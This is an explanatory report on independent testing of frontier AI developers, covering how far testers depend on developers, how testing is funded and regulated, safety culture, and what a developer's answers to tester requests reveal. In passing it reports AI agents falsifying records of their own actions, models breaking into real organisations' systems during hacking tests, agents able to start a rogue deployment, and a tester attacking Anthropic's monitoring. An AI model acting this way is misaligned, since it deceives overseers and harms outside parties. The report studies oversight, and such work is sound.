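### How dependence reduces requests

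A tester working for a fixed fee loses money on every extra week, so it has a reason not to ask for one. A daily rate gives it a reason to ask for more time, but a tester that earns most of its income from one developer still has to worry about losing the contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also lists less visible ties, such as staff who hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or who later take a job at one they assessed. It cites research that found incentives like these push financial auditors' findings in management's favour.

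A developer's choice of tester can reduce the number of changes requested even if no tester changes its behaviour. If three equally honest testers would ask for two, five and ten changes, a developer that always picks the least demanding one will get two requests, while one that chooses at random will get nearly six on average. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities that the banks wanted to sell, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

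An AI developer has some reason not to pick the most lenient tester, because approval from a demanding one is worth more, but only if customers and officials can tell the two apart. That is difficult when neither tester publishes what it asked the developer for.

The need to be invited back affects even testers who take no money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR has admitted that its wish to preserve relations with developers influenced its Frontier Risk Report. Public funding does not solve the problem. UK AISI gets its budget from the British government, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

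A tester may make few requests for reasons other than dependence on the developer. It may have a finished set of questions and need nothing else, or it may sensibly drop a request that the developer could not arrange before launch.

### Who pays the testers now

METR gets most of its money from donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, and takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It earns a small part of its income under a contract to advise the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the European Commission. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. With that much money, METR can afford to turn down a test if it dislikes the terms.

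But METR uses a lot of free computing from the companies it assesses. According to NPR, it has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them because of this computing and its work on unreleased models. By METR's estimate, the free computing it used in the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of the $71 million committed to it. The comparison is rough, because the commitments may cover several years and METR also receives free computing for other work. Still, METR could probably have paid for that computing itself, but it could not have bought access to an unreleased model, so its dependence on the companies for access is more serious.

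Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, rate free credits as a weaker basis for independence than a grant, because a company can withdraw credits at its discretion while a tester controls a grant for as long as it runs. They studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them had partial independence at most. This result is weaker than it sounds because the study's definition of independence already includes being able to continue without a provider's approval, and the projects concerned African languages, institutions and users, not secret frontier models.

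More money also does not quickly produce more testers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Qualified testers often know the people they assess. METR works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths during their careers. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project requires against possible bias.

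Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, whereas the nonprofits discussing similar pilots would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt AI, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, which a harsh evaluation could damage.

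NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this conflict. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. In its defence, its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, and a company of Accenture's size could survive losing one client more easily than a small tester that depends on fees. But Accenture may lose much more if the wider partnership ends than if it loses the evaluation contract.

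Financial auditors once had a similar conflict. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. There is no sign that Accenture has softened a finding, but no comparable rule applies to it.

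### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether different rules change auditors' behaviour comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

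The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Plants under the new system then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

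The cut in emissions shows that honest reports changed what the plants did. The regulator could punish plants and even close them, so the owners had a reason to care about an accurate reading. An unfavourable report on an AI model rarely has such a direct consequence.

### What carries over to AI

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic both chose and pays its evaluator. Paying evaluators centrally would remove part of that conflict of interest. It would make little difference to METR, which takes no fee, but METR would benefit if developers could not decide whether to invite it back.

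Random assignment would be much harder with AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements, while the few organisations that test frontier models tend to specialise. A lottery that sent SecureBio to look for loss of control and METR to test virology would produce independent but poor assessments. Choosing at random among testers with the same speciality would work better, but some specialities may have only one or two qualified testers.

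Re-checks worked in Gujarat partly because a second inspector could measure the same chimney with a standard method. Two honest testers of an AI model could easily disagree about the same runs, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A re-check could at least show whether someone had misreported the runs or left out an unwelcome result.

The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, which a second measurement could expose. But an AI tester who has asked for too little time or access can report true numbers from a weak test, and a second tester working under the same terms would confirm them. The second tester would need more time or access than the first to expose the weakness.

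The researchers in Gujarat tested their changes together, so the results do not show how well central payment would work if developers still chose their testers.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that developers pay into a common fund, which would then select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about as much as a large American company pays for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to ease competition-law concerns about rival companies pooling their money.

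The main objection to a voluntary fund is that a company could leave it after a damaging report. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay into a fund for testing. A separate administrator would assign testers after comparing their evaluation plans. Companies could object to a tester with a documented conflict or without the right qualifications, but could not pick a friendlier one. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original testers could veto.

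Such a fund would come close to the Gujarat system, but several of the institutions it requires do not exist yet. Some of the paper's authors also work for evaluation organisations, which might receive work from the fund. The shortage of testers is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost. METR raised more in six months than the most any one company would pay under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, but still could not hire fast enough.

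### Licensed verification bodies

Fathom and other supporters of independent verification organisations want governments to license expert private bodies to check AI systems. A licence could require these bodies to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and the state could revoke the licence of any body that misbehaved. In *Key Institutional Considerations*, Kalkar and colleagues add that licences should cover particular kinds of work, so that a body qualified to assess AI tutors in schools would not automatically be licensed to assess hacking ability.

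However, licensing testers does not stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. The credit rating agencies that failed before 2008 had official status too. Under a bill in Ohio, each licensed body would choose which risks to assess, so a developer could presumably look for one that did not cover the developer's weak points. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five approved bodies, and a company whose system passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to have their systems tested, but also a financial reason to prefer a lenient tester. Licensing would therefore work better if someone other than the developer assigned the tester.

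### Rules on conflicts of interest

Another remedy is to exclude testers with close ties to developers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) examines the European Commission's proposed rules for the outside experts it may appoint to evaluate models. The draft considers shared ownership, management, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months, but not research funding, free computing or seats on advisory boards. It also does not require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years.

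Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, wants experts to have no current ties to any developer, to publish their interests and to wait 12 months before joining one. He would allow past ties until August 2028, because most qualified people have them. Even then, if free computing counts as a current tie, METR and many academics might have to give it up before serving as experts.

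Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating testers after a fixed period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Testers would then have less reason to please a developer, since they would have to leave anyway. But testers learn from long experience with a company. Because METR knew of an important condition from reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot, it noticed that the 2026 sabotage report left that condition out. A newcomer might not have noticed.

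### What the law compels

Testers most need the law when a developer has refused a request and they have nothing to offer in return. Existing laws differ widely in how much they help testers in that situation.

| Law, code or bill | What it requires | Could a tester use it to obtain a change the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories arrange outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions | Not directly |
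| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Developers give access to the Commission or experts it appoints | Yes, if the Commission appoints the tester and supports the request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Possibly, if a critical audit has consequences |
| California SB 813 | Testers can apply for state designation, but developers need not use them | No |
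| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill | Very large developers would undergo an assessment every six months | Not unless Congress passes it, and then it depends on the final terms |

The European code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it appeared in 2025. Developers that sign agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is no more dangerous than one they have already shown to be acceptably safe, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable tester. Signatories use these commitments to show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act. A tester can cite the code's figure of 20 business days when negotiating, but cannot insist that a developer appoint it or give it that much time.

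The Commission has much stronger powers under the AI Act itself, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the law or to investigate a serious risk, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

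The Commission's draft rules of March 2026 interpret this access broadly to include, as Uuk explains, the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That goes further than both OpenAI's November agreements and Anthropic's agreement with METR, which excludes model architecture. The Commission could also make a developer switch off logging that might reveal how the evaluators were testing the model.

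Uuk asked for clearer wording on access to a version of the model without its safeguards, another common request. The draft also set no minimum length for an evaluation and did not require the Commission to publish the results. A tester appointed as an expert would have the state's authority behind its requests but might be unable to tell the public what it found. These rules give no right of access to testers the Commission has not appointed.

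Illinois has gone furthest in the United States in requiring independent audits. Kalkar and colleagues report that SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires audits of how large frontier developers assess catastrophic risks. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies. NPR overlooked this law when it said in the autumn that no law mandated outside evaluations, although the audits do not start until 2028.

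The Illinois law could strengthen testers' position with developers because a developer will need a completed audit every year. An auditor who is refused important records could say so in the audit, and the company would have to explain the refusal. But Kalkar and colleagues don't mention anybody who chooses the auditor or any rule for settling disputes over access. If developers choose their own auditors, they can still look for ones who ask for less access, and even a financially independent auditor could want to be reappointed the next year.

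California's two laws, both from September 2026, mainly concern testers. SB 813 lets a state agency officially recognise organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Both could help outsiders identify serious testers, but a developer can still refuse a recognised tester's request.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license the bodies that carry out its six-monthly assessments. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a bill in October, and they also describe a separate discussion draft in Congress that would protect licensed testers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection might make testers feel freer to publish unwelcome findings, but the draft would also override some state laws on AI.

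Without a law, developers make the final decision about which testers get access, including under the White House accord. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that Anthropic compared METR's new position with that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside the largest banks. METR may see as much as such an inspector does. But unlike a bank, which cannot stop admitting its regulator, Anthropic can end or narrow the voluntary arrangement when the current terms run out.

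Kalkar and colleagues propose that a developer that objects to a tester's request should have to suggest an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. In the hypothetical hacking test described earlier, the arbitrator could have ordered the developer to let the tester run the unfiltered model on the developer's own machines. But that developer planned to launch in three weeks. Unless the release had to wait for the decision, the developer could lose the arbitration and still launch the model before anyone had tested it properly.

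## What does a developer's responsiveness show about its security and safety culture?

While outside testing remains voluntary, developers choose how to answer each request, so outsiders can try to infer from the answers how a company treats safety in matters they never see. They would learn little about a company that granted a request under an arbitrator's order. How much they learn from a voluntary answer depends on what they mean by safety culture and how much of a burden granting the request would be for the developer.

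### What safety culture means

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats warnings, errors and risk when safety competes with other goals. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under that definition, an organisation has a good safety culture when it and its people give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

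The group looked for visible signs of attitudes because nobody can inspect attitudes directly. It expected every company to reply "But this is what we do already", and it warned that staff can follow good procedures mechanically. Several of its signs concern outsiders. It said that managers with a good safety culture invite external scrutiny, and that their response to a review is an important sign of how well the culture works. Its questions for judging a plant include whether managers act on findings promptly and can name changes that resulted. The group meant these questions to help organisations examine themselves, not to serve as a yes/no checklist, so using them to grade an AI company from outside goes beyond their intended purpose.

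The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, complained that the IAEA's definition described an ideal without saying how to reach it. He divided safety culture into four parts:

- a reporting culture, in which people report their own errors and near misses
- a just culture, in which they know where the line runs between an honest mistake and a reckless act
- a flexible culture, in which authority passes to the people with the most relevant skill during an emergency
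- a learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and carries out the reforms they call for.

Reason thought the last of these was probably the easiest to set up and the hardest to make work, because organisations find it much easier to collect and analyse information than to act on it. He recalled a man from Barings, the failed British bank, saying ruefully that there had always seemed to be something more pressing to do. An AI company three weeks before a launch could easily put off acting for the same reason.

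If Reason is right, acting on what a tester finds is stronger evidence of a safety culture than inviting the tester. Anthropic showed some openness when it had METR review its 2025 sabotage report. It also investigated its own training further and, as a result, corrected a claim that had favoured the company, which is better evidence that it can learn.

Reason also warned that anyone convinced their organisation has a good safety culture is almost certainly mistaken. Organisations with unusually few accidents are "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure" (Reason, 2000). A developer that publishes an unflattering account of its own mistakes may therefore have a better safety culture than a rival that reports none.

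### How security differs

Security aims to prevent deliberate harm, such as theft or sabotage, while safety mainly aims to prevent accidents. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) explains that the two cultures rest on similar principles but handle information differently. Safety staff normally share what they learn so that a fault at one plant does not recur at another, while security staff normally restrict information to a small group to keep it from attackers.

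Openness about safety and secrecy about security both have exceptions. If a safety analysis reveals a way to cause serious damage, the plant should protect the details. The public may also need some general information about security. Safety and security can also conflict physically, because a barrier that slows attackers can delay the fire brigade.

A company can therefore be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Applied to AI testing, which the nuclear reports do not discuss, the two concepts suggest somewhat different behaviour:

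| Situation | What a good safety culture predicts | What a commitment to security predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A tester asks to read the chain of thought | Agreement, because it makes the test more reliable | Agreement, with limits on who can copy the text |
| A tester with insecure servers asks for an unfiltered model | An offer of another way to run the test | A refusal to send the model to those servers |
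| A tester finds a flaw in a safeguard | A quick repair and an explanation of the cause | A repair before anyone publishes the details |
| A fault appears at a contractor that several developers use | An early warning to the others | The same warning, but through a private channel |
| An employee tells a tester about a problem | Protection from reprisals | An inquiry if the employee also disclosed secrets |

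A developer can satisfy both in most of these situations, but the last is the hardest. Specialists quoted by Reason warned that if a company disciplines even one person because of a report, people could stop making useful reports. Companies still have to protect their secrets, and too little is public about OpenAI's October dismissals to tell whether they were ordinary security enforcement or a failure of safety culture.

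### Three readings of an answer

People disagree about what it shows when a developer agrees to a request or refuses one. Some people think agreement shows commitment. When a tester asks for more time shortly before a launch, the developer must weigh safety against its schedule, which is the kind of conflict that safety culture is supposed to resolve. Agreeing takes up engineers' time in their busiest weeks and risks bad news that the developer could usually avoid by refusing. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to do this repeatedly. OpenAI invited METR back twice during the Hugging Face investigation, and on the last visit METR discovered that agents had falsified records of their own actions.

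A more cynical view is that agreeing to outside testing is an easy way for a company to manage its reputation. A developer that gives a respected tester ten days of access can name the tester in its system card, reassure its customers and argue that the industry doesn't need regulation. It chooses the tester and can often redact the report. A company interested only in its reputation would grant plenty of requests, especially visible ones that were unlikely to change its plans.

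Some events of 2026 fit this view. In July the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several of these companies were working with outside testers that year, which evidently did not stop them from weakening their commitments, though they may have had other reasons for doing so.

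The cynical view can be right even if employees act in good faith. Reason describes organisations that find a way to reduce their anxiety and then repeat it whether or not it works. Sincere employees could come to treat outside tests this way, feeling reassured when a model passes without asking whether the test could have detected the danger.

According to a third view, refusal can be good security. If a thief steals an unfiltered model from a tester, most of the harm falls on the victims of the thief's attacks, who had no say in the negotiations over access. A careful developer would refuse to send the model to insecure servers, even if refusing made it look secretive. A careless one might agree in order to win praise. The security team may also know about a threat that it cannot describe without helping an attacker. On this view, a developer that agrees to everything should worry people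 more than one that sometimes refuses.

Each of these views is right about some requests. Few people would call it a security problem for a developer to state the limits of a test in its system card, or a sign of good safety culture to email an unfiltered model to anyone who asked.

### What one answer is worth

The real rates are unknown, so this example uses invented numbers to show how much an outsider should learn from a developer's answer to a single report. Suppose the outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is committed to safety, meaning that it would accept a substantial loss, such as a delayed launch, to avoid a serious risk.

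Suppose a tester makes an easy request, such as adding one sentence to the system card, and that committed developers grant such requests 90% of the time and uncommitted ones 70%. Among 100 developers of each kind, 90 committed and 70 uncommitted ones would say yes, so a yes raises the chance that a developer is committed from 50% to 56% (90 out of 160). Only 10 committed and 30 uncommitted developers would say no, so a refusal lowers that chance to 25%.

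The tester then asks for something harder to grant, such as a two-week delay to finish the test. Committed developers agree 60% of the time and uncommitted ones 15%. If the developer agrees, the estimated probability that it is committed rises to 80% (60 of the 75 that agree), and if it refuses, the probability falls to 32% (40 of the 125 that refuse).

Agreeing to a dangerous request can be evidence against a developer's commitment to security and safety. Suppose a tester asks for an unfiltered model on insecure servers, and committed developers agree 10% of the time, while uncommitted ones agree 30% of the time.

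| Invented request | Committed developers that agree | Uncommitted developers that agree | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and safe | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Costly to the developer, but safe | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| Dangerous to other people | 10% | 30% | 25% | 56% |

To update the odds that a developer is committed, the outsider multiplies the initial odds, here 1 to 1, by the chance that a committed developer would give the answer divided by the chance that an uncommitted one would. If the developer says yes to a request that demands a lot of it, that ratio is 60 to 15, so the odds become 4 to 1. If the request demands little, a yes raises the odds to only about 1.3 to 1.

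The most informative answers to safe requests are therefore agreeing to a burdensome one and refusing an easy one. Refusing a burdensome request also counts against a developer, but less, because many committed developers refuse too. Agreeing to an easy request is the most common answer and the least informative. In this example, developers grant 80% of easy requests, and each yes raises the estimate by only six percentage points.

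A developer could try to make up for this by advertising a long list of easy concessions. Five of them would raise the estimate to about 78% if the developer had decided on each one independently. But if the communications department decided once to be accommodating, outsiders would learn little more from all five than from the first.

The price of a response doesn't always show how much it sets back the developer's other goals. The free computing that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation was cheap for a company of its size. OpenAI probably risked more by letting METR publish unflattering findings, though OpenAI had already disclosed its role by then.

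Refusals to share information that a developer could easily disclose deserve more attention than they usually get. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI withheld its danger thresholds, which might be sensitive, and the procedure for registering them, which probably is not. Anthropic's omission of a condition from its report on Opus 4.6 may have been an oversight, which would be a weaker sign of its safety culture than a deliberate refusal.

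Outsiders could interpret a developer's responses better if they knew the reasons for them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer publish a follow-up report stating which of an embedded evaluator's recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so, and then report its progress. Publishing a plan takes fairly little effort, but it makes later inaction visible, so an uncommitted developer would have more reason to avoid publishing one.

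### Why the known answers can mislead

Even with the right rates, an outsider could draw the wrong conclusion, because the public answers come only from developers that let testers in, and those developers are not a representative sample. The four companies in METR's early 2026 exercise appear to have taken the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Axios reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta was fourth. xAI, which was not in the exercise, fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

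The index scores may partly reflect companies' use of outside testers, so they do not independently confirm that the four are safer. But if the least committed developers don't take part, comparing the participants will miss the largest differences. METR's offer of a silent exit could have had a similar effect.

Testers also distort the sample by asking for what they expect to get. Suppose they make only requests that committed developers grant 98% of the time and uncommitted ones 95%. If an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that a developer is committed, a granted request raises it to just 51%. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the developer's almost perfect record.

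The people who deal with testers may not be typical of the company. METR thanked staff at all four developers for their substantial effort in the exercise. It also disclosed that an Anthropic employee had started the separate project in which METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. One motivated employee can apparently do a lot to make a company responsive, so the company may become less responsive if that employee leaves.

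Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about a whole system or organisation from one part of it. The researchers who help a tester usually don't set the launch date or respond to alarms at night. At OpenAI, staff made time for METR's investigators in August 2026, but in June the on-call staff had advised against stopping the test run that later led to the attack. The error can also make a developer look worse than it is, for example when a cautious lawyer delays a contract that the safety team wants to sign.

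Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, through periodic in-depth assessments, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Outsiders who can see only a developer's answers to testers should at least give more weight to recent answers from several departments than to a single old one.

### The test incidents of 2026

The claim that openness indicates good safety practice should be testable. METR published its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 19 May 2026. Between July and September, all four companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. At first sight, these break-ins count against the claim.

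It is weak evidence, however, because all four companies took part and had incidents. A comparison would need similar information about developers that did not take part. Those developers may have had fewer incidents, or they may have run fewer tests, checked their records less carefully or not disclosed what they found.

Suppose two developers' models both cause an incident in 1 out of 10,000 hacking tests. One developer runs 100,000 tests and detects 80% of the incidents. The other runs 10,000 and detects 20%. If both publish everything they find, the first will report eight incidents on average and the second 0.2, so it will usually report none. The first developer looks 40 times worse, although its models are equally safe and it watches them more closely.

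Publishing the number of tests, as Anthropic did, would reduce this distortion. Meta and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures.

METR's exercise also covered AI agents working inside the companies, while many of the incidents happened in hacking tests that a contractor hosted. At least one of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, before the exercise began. METR also did find some risk, concluding that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

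How the companies handled their incidents may be more revealing than how many they had. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their first cases within about a week of finding them, whereas Google commented only after a newspaper reported its incidents. The difference partly reflects the facts of each case, such as how much damage the model did. But all four companies had agreed to take part in METR's exercise, so their agreement did not help outsiders predict which would be most forthcoming when something went wrong.

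### Does openness lead to better safety?

A study could answer this question by measuring how open developers are to outside testers and then comparing the harm they later cause. There appears to be no such study of AI developers. It would also be hard to separate the effect of openness from other differences between the companies, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few years of testing.

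Some related evidence comes from hospitals. *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates* (Toffolutti and Stuckler, 2019) compared 137 English hospital groups using data from 2012 to 2014, measuring openness with a staff survey and adjusting for operating capacity. A one-point higher score on the standardised openness scale was associated with a 6.48% lower death rate. According to PhillyVoice, Toffolutti said that good procedures for reporting errors, near misses and incidents mattered most.

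This is a large difference, but the study does not show that openness caused it. Better managers might both encourage staff to speak and run safer wards, or staff might speak more freely where things are going well. The study also measured openness among a hospital's own employees, not towards outside inspectors, so it is more relevant to whether AI companies listen to their engineers than to how they respond to METR.

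Reason describes a reporting programme at British Airways that protected most pilots from discipline for incidents they reported. The number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports that the airline classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Pilots were generally reporting more, so the fall is unlikely to mean that they had stopped reporting. But this is one airline with no comparison group, and changes in training or equipment might explain the improvement.

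Reason also points out that in 1995 a passenger's risk of a fatal accident was 42 times higher on the worst airlines than on the best. He believed differences in safety culture probably explained most of the gap. That is plausible, because airlines fly similar aircraft and train crews to similar standards, but he did not calculate how much of the gap was due to culture and how much to money or local conditions.

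The evidence from nuclear power is less direct. In 1991 the IAEA said that a plant's long-term safety record reflects its safety culture, but it gave no data to support this. Later research on nuclear power or the chemical industry may have tested the claim. More generally, *Just Culture*, a book on how organisations should treat people who report mistakes, acknowledges that systematic evidence for the value of reporting is modest. Its chapter *Safety Reporting and Honest Disclosure* calls that value "almost an article of faith" among safety specialists.

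The Gujarat experiment described earlier comes closest to testing outside scrutiny itself. Plants cut their pollution after the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. That result supports independent auditing backed by a regulator, but it does not show that plants which volunteered for scrutiny would have been cleaner. Outsiders would need evidence of such a link to judge an AI developer by its responsiveness.

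A similar study of AI would also need a reliable measure of harm. English hospitals record deaths whether or not their staff are open about mistakes, but many AI incidents become known only if a developer looks for them and reports them. Until someone other than the developers can count incidents, the most open developers may continue to appear to have the worst records.

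## How can an outsider judge a developer's claims about outside testing?

When developers announce outside tests, they usually name the testers and describe the testers' access in general terms. An outsider can compare these announcements with several published standards. Nobody enforces the standards, and testers and their colleagues wrote most of them, but the standards are a good guide to what to look for.

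### The published standards

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, the standard that recommends at least 20 business days for many evaluations. Adan and colleagues summarise its other conditions. The tester must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The tester also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope and methods of the testing and how the results are presented. A tester can publish a completed AEF-1 checklist with its report.

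The Forum also issued the open letter of autumn 2026 on evaluators' independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. The signatories want every frontier developer to do so, on five conditions:

- **Independence.** Frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and do not make its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
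- **Different kinds of expertise.** Each company admits several organisations and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can go directly to the company's board.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering finding does not expose the evaluator to a vengeful lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
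- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The letter's signatories, who acted in a personal capacity, include Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and other staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Two months later, Transluce accepted access to OpenAI that it described as "not comparable" to an employee's. A tester can reasonably ask for more access and accept less, but its staff's signatures on the letter don't show that its agreements meet the letter's conditions.

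In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, but as the levels rise they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. AAL-1 matched the best practice at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

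People could easily misread these levels as safety ratings. An auditor at AAL-2 might find good evidence that a developer's practices are poor, so a company that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without publishing the conclusion would reveal very little about its safety. The assurance levels also differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which cover only what a tester can do with a model.

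*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, covers in more detail what happens after a tester makes a request or finds a problem. Besides the explained refusals and follow-up reports mentioned earlier, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly that list any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. They also want one senior employee to be accountable for the developer's response.

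The industry's view is more cautious. In its August report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". They can confirm a company's results, make its methods more robust or supply expertise it lacks. In all three roles, the outsider supports an assessment the company's own team is already carrying out.

### Where the standards agree and conflict

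The AI Evaluator Forum, Brundage and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues all want independent testers who control their own conclusions, and all would let developers protect some secrets. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote much of the material. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, whom NPR identifies as the Forum's chair, is the first author of AEF-1 and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Four of his co-authors on that paper also worked on *Embedded Assessments*.

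When a developer agrees with testers, its agreement counts for more because it has less reason to share their views. In September 2026, OpenAI said assessors should control their findings and both sides should disclose methods and conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An outsider can therefore hold OpenAI to these conditions without relying on a standard that testers wrote.

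The conflicts are mostly about who decides whether evaluators get in and what they can examine. The Forum wants all frontier developers to admit evaluators, while the phrase "where appropriate" leaves that decision to each company. OpenAI wants developers and testers to agree on scope and access before testing starts, while Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge. That difference could matter a great deal in an investigation like the one after the Hugging Face attack, where METR could not follow a lead about training because training was out of scope.

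The standards also set very different minimums for access. A two-week test through an ordinary interface could meet AEF-1's minimum but would fall far short of the letter's. AEF-1 covers any independent evaluation and the letter covers embedded ones, so the two don't strictly conflict, but developers can choose the more convenient standard. A company could promise "employee-like" access and then announce that its tests comply with AEF-1.

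Charnock and colleagues want a developer to explain refusals to the evaluator, not to the public. The letter asks evaluators to publish the nature of their access, which would show what they received but not necessarily what they requested. Neither clearly requires a public list of rejected requests, so Transluce goes further than both by promising to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

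The letter's five conditions also do not require a developer to fix what evaluators find or to explain why it has not, so a company could satisfy all of them and ignore every report. Charnock and colleagues' follow-up report would make ignoring the findings harder to hide.

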